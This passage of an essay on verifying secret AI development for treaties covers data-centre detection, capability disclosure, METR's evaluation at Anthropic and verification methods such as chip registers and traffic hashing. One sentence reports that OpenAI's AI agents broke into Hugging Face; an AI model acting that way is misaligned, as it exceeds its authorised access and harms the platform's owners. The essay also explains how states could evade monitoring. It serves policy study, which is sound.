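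Construction would be much more visible. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables such a site would need. Few shipyards can build large pressure-resistant hulls, and those that can are well known and can be monitored by satellite. But this evidence would be gone if the work was finished before anyone started looking.

Maintenance visits would then be the best remaining sign. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Many faults need someone to replace a part or clean a connection, so ships would probably have to keep returning to the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that building underwater is possible but would be a much harder way to break a treaty than hiding a site on land.

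### A shrinking trace

The computation needed to train an AI model of a given ability keeps falling because researchers find better training methods, whereas a fission bomb still requires about as many fissions per kiloton as it did in 1949. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed drops to about a third each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. They add that progress could speed up if AI takes over more of the research.

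Chips also improve, doing about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Together, the two trends would cut the power needed to train the same model by a factor of 4.8 a year. If both continued and the developer could get the latest chips, a 29-day run that needs 130 MW today would need 27 MW in a year and less than 6 MW in two. It would fall below the 10 MW limit after about twenty months.

The eight-year run in the table therefore makes little sense. If the owner of 1,000 H100s waited two years for better methods, the run would need only a ninth of the operations. It would then take eleven months and finish five years sooner than if it had started at once.

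The leading developers have used these savings to train more capable models, so their sites keep growing. Epoch AI's digest *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A state trying to match the newest models would have to build on roughly that scale, and rivals would very probably see the site from orbit. Matching what the leaders could do two years earlier might take no more power than a few thousand homes use.

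## What outsiders can learn about an AI system's capability

In 1949, debris on a few sheets of filter paper showed that the Soviet Union could set off an atomic bomb, what the bomb's core was made of and, to within a few days, when it had exploded. Cooling fans and power lines show only how much computing a site can do. A trace of AI development would be as informative as the debris only if it showed what a model can do and when it became able to do it.

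There is a short argument that no such trace exists:

1. A dangerous capability does not appear in any single physical event.
2. The chips that produce it also do permitted work, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart.
3. The developer can keep the finished model inside its own building.
4. Therefore nothing outside the building reveals the capability.

The premises are largely true, but the conclusion is too strong.

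### No moment of explosion

A fission bomb either explodes or doesn't, whereas an AI model improves gradually during training, and its developer learns what it can do by testing it. The threshold for a dangerous capability is partly a matter of definition, and even people with full access to a model can disagree about whether the model has reached it.

In August 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, produced a public and a private version of a report on how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI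 models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, a difference from 2 that no instrument outside a data centre could detect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

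Some proposed treaties avoid the problem by limiting the computation in a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above a fixed number of operations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Some drafters are more cautious than others, but a thousandfold spread also suggests that nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous.

A large training run is a physical event, and a rival may well see the site that hosts it. But much of a model's ability can come from work done after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers usually then add reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training process rewards good results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's models changed little on a measure of pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost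 three years later. Most of the company's progress in that time came from work done after pretraining.

When a developer discovers that a model has a new ability, outsiders may have almost nothing to detect. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an unreleased model's solutions to ten problems on which mathematicians had made no real progress for at least ten years. The computation for all ten would have cost a customer about $2,000. Even if all of that had gone on electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would have bought 20 megawatt-hours, which a 130 MW data centre uses in about nine minutes.

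### The same chips for different work

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) observe in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that computing power has far more peaceful uses than the material for a nuclear bomb. A state caught with a secret stock of weapons-grade plutonium would have to account for it, but a state with 100,000 AI chips can say that it uses them to answer customers' questions, which may be true most of the time.

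Up close, training looks different from answering questions because the chips exchange far more data. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could use this difference to prevent secret training by allowing fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text but not the results that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart are less hopeful about identifying the type of work from power readings, because an operator could disguise it. Brief access to the operator's code would help, because inspectors could learn what each type of work looks like on that equipment.

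All of this requires access to the site. Even knowing for certain whether chips were training a model or running one would not show whether the model was dangerous, because harmless models also need training and dangerous ones do their damage while answering requests.

### A model that stays inside

A model of 500 billion numbers, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. It gives off nothing in storage, and a stored bomb gives off almost nothing. But the Soviet Union needed to test its bomb design, and the test released debris. An AI developer can test a model thousands of times without anyone outside noticing.

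OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 show how far a model's abilities can exceed what the public knows about them. In February, *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that another unreleased model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points in a plane, a subject Paul Erdős opened 80 years earlier. The ten results followed in August. OpenAI released the finished version of the model behind them, GPT-6 Astra, about five weeks later, in the same week that Axios published *AI is changing math* (2026).

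AI companies have a strong reason to release their models, because chips are expensive and customers pay to use the models. The writer Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. A company that kept its best model to itself for years would give up a lot of revenue. A government project would face much less of this pressure, and even a company might prefer to use a model privately if it sped up research on the next one.

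Outsiders can learn about an AI system's capability only if the developer reveals it, an employee talks, a spy steals records, or somebody uses the system in a way that affects the world outside, and none of these has to happen.

### 722 manuscripts

OpenAI made its largest disclosure on 6 October 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that three contained a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

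The manuscripts were in one respect better evidence than the debris of 1949. Only a handful of laboratories could analyse a filter paper, but anyone with the training can check a proof, and about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check it. The manuscripts showed that the model had crossed a threshold, but they did not reveal how large it was or how OpenAI had trained it. They carried the date of release, not the date when the model first became able to do the work.

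A correct proof by a machine can also read just like one by a mathematician, whereas plutonium fission leaves a recognisable mixture of isotopes. A government that wanted to use a proof-writing model secretly could publish its results a few at a time under human names. OpenAI chose to publish hundreds of results in one day, and so many at once could hardly have come from people alone. If it had withheld them, outsiders could only have guessed from its earlier announcements that such a model was coming.

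### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November OpenAI published something closer to an instrument reading. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N words or word fragments, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, then e^−L is the typical probability that the model gives to the right answer. The table applies this to loss figures that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) takes from the announcement.

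| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of the company's 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the new rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

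Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use loss as a shared threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal as a promise by each company not to pass a given limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's loss curve and remarked that developers rarely share such data.

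Companies have good reason not to publish figures like OpenAI's. Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and says the decision to publish took some thought. An outsider could not have produced them, because the test text comes from OpenAI's own code. A rival could not easily compare them with its own figures either, because, as Mowshowitz points out, companies divide text into fragments differently and train on different data, and both change the score.

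Loss is also only a rough guide to capability. It does not take reinforcement learning into account, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Two indexes of model capability show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this difference, that models vary in how well they use a longer output.

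Attentive outsiders may already have had most of the explanation for the break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that it matches what was publicly known: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Greg Brockman, its president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research paying off at once. This reading is plausible and would explain the break without any contribution from AI to the research. But it also depends on what an executive chose to say, and nobody could have worked out a sevenfold change from his remark.

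### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a METR study that drew on much more than a published curve. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

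One analysis concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when the calculation included other developers' models. The analysis also included a guess that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

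METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasoning. METR kept the right to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. The American government also withheld its evidence in 1949, but it had collected the samples itself, whereas Anthropic decided what the public could see of an assessment of its own work.

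Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the access added a lot. He writes that someone with only public models to go on could argue that there had been a single jump, with the release of Anthropic's Mythos, and no lasting change of pace, but that the company's internal models rule this out. An anonymous critic, nostalgebraist, replies in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the change is visible in the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the scores of released models on many tests. Epoch AI had already used the index to find that progress across the industry sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024.

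The critic is probably right that outsiders could see a speed-up, but they could not see its cause. METR attributes most of it to AI doing research, while nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was simply late to a gain that OpenAI had made in 2024, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. If METR is right, the speed-up could continue, whereas catching up would give a gain only once. Anthropic redacted the evidence that might settle the question, and even METR was unsure how to interpret much of it.

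### Waiting for somebody to use it

Outsiders can learn about a capability from the traces its use leaves, because customers test products, victims investigate break-ins, and scientists read each other's papers. METR (2026) relied on this when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It found the company's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion that the model posed very little risk of automating research, partly because no one had publicly reported that the model had done so in any key field. The absence of such reports is meaningful when many people can try a model, but it is very weak evidence when only the developer can use it.

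Signs of an AI system's capability are sometimes unintended. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in an incident that METR later investigated. But a break-in alone does not show that AI was responsible, since skilled people also break into computers. Investigators would have to recover the attacker's records or recognise a speed and scale that no human team could manage, and a careful attacker could slow down to avoid being identified that way.

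Observing how an AI system is used also shows only the minimum it can do, because its developer can sell a weaker version, or use the full model for one purpose and hide what else it can do. Most importantly, the evidence comes late. Joe-1's debris came from a test, whereas a government that learns of a rival's AI from its first serious use is closer to the position of Japan in August 1945, which learned that the United States had an atomic bomb when one was dropped on Hiroshima.

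### Forecasts instead of evidence

Without a signal, governments have to estimate, as the CIA did before Joe-1. In October 2026 Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

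The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd made a bolder forecast than most, predicting that the best model would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Models reached 94 per cent by September.

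The pace inside Anthropic also surprised specialists. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already speeding up research much more than he had realised.

The errors run in the same direction as the CIA's, but that is not enough reason to bring every forecast date forward. American officials overestimated the Soviet arsenal once they knew about the first bomb, and one period of 18 months is a small sample. It is more instructive that company leaders made the best forecasts. They had an interest in predicting fast progress, but they also knew what their unreleased models could do, so they had less need to forecast.

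Todd could score these predictions only because companies publish their revenue and outsiders can test released models. Nobody can score a forecast about a secret programme until the secret comes out. In 1949 the debris exposed the CIA's error within weeks. A similar error about a rival's AI could last as long as the rival kept its model in-house.

### What states could do with consent

Researchers have proposed many ways to check on AI development, mostly to support a future treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten of them by the permission they need. Five, including satellite images and customs records, need little or none. Three require the suspected state to admit inspectors, and two require special chips. Without permission, outsiders can mostly learn about equipment, and nearly all the methods that come closest to revealing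 a model's abilities need permission.

| Proposal | What it could show | Readiness | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips exist and where they are | Manual counts possible now; automatic location needs more secure chips | Chip makers and the states that hold chips |
| Recording data-centre traffic | Whether a known site's traffic matches its declared work | A design that nobody has built | The operator |
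| Inspectors | What equipment a site has and perhaps what it is doing | Visits possible now; reliable checks on the work need years of research | The host state |
| Resident evaluators | What a model can do and how fast models are improving | In use at some American companies | The developer |
| Whistleblower protection | Anything an employee knows | Ready | The host state, unless the employee leaves or reports in secret |

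A chip register would track each AI chip from the factory to the data centre. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check a chip's location after that. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be no more than 300 kilometres away. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer in its place. Like the calcium records from Bitterfeld, even a perfect register would show the size of a programme but not what it had achieved. Koopmanschap and Barten add that inspectors who cannot find hidden sites will monitor only the chips that a state chooses to declare.

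Cankaya and colleagues propose recording everything that enters or leaves a known data centre. A device on each cable would turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that change completely if the data change at all and that nobody can turn back into the data. Inspectors would keep the hashes and leave the data with the operator. Later, they could ask the operator to send the data from a period of their choice to a secure facility, which would check that the data match the hashes and repeat the computation without showing the inspectors the data.

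Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. They acknowledge that somebody has to watch the building to make sure no cable bypasses the device, and that the device cannot find an undeclared data centre. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, so by itself it would not prevent a developer from training a forbidden model and keeping it there.

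Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as a state let them in. Finding out what the chips have been used for is harder, and Wasil and colleagues think it would probably require chips that log their activity. To test a model, inspectors would also have to be sure that the operator had given them the right one. Comparing its hash with the hash of the model in daily use would help, but Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage. They think states could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, given strong political will and some participation by the country being inspected. Most of the methods they examine, however, need years of development.

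Resident evaluators come closest to providing the kind of evidence the filter papers did, because they can measure capability directly. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. A shorter visit yields much less evidence. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days with the model and relied mainly on Anthropic's own answers, including scores on 212 tests. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. These arrangements are between American organisations that broadly trust each other. Placing a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic, or an American one at a Chinese laboratory, would be much harder to agree on.

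Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes among the measures states could introduce soonest, because they need no new technology. Wasil and colleagues point to the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. In 2016 three people who had reported the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million between them.

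How well this would work against a secret AI project depends on how many people know about it. If each of n people has an independent probability p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person independently has a one in a thousand chance of exposing a secret project, a project of 1,000 people has a 63 per cent chance of exposure, and one of 50 people has a 5 per cent chance. The real chance could be lower, because a government would choose loyal staff and frighten all of them at once. Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organisation small as an obvious way to evade detection, and an organisation that uses AI for much of its research may not need many people.

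Baker and colleagues also include national intelligence, which a state may be able to carry out alone. A spy or hacker who copied a developer's test results could learn what METR learned at Anthropic, without permission or redactions. This is the nearest equivalent to the flights of 1949, but it is much less dependable. Spying requires an agent with access or a vulnerable network, and the other side can plant false records. The findings are also hard to prove to anyone else, whereas in 1949 the British could collect their own debris.
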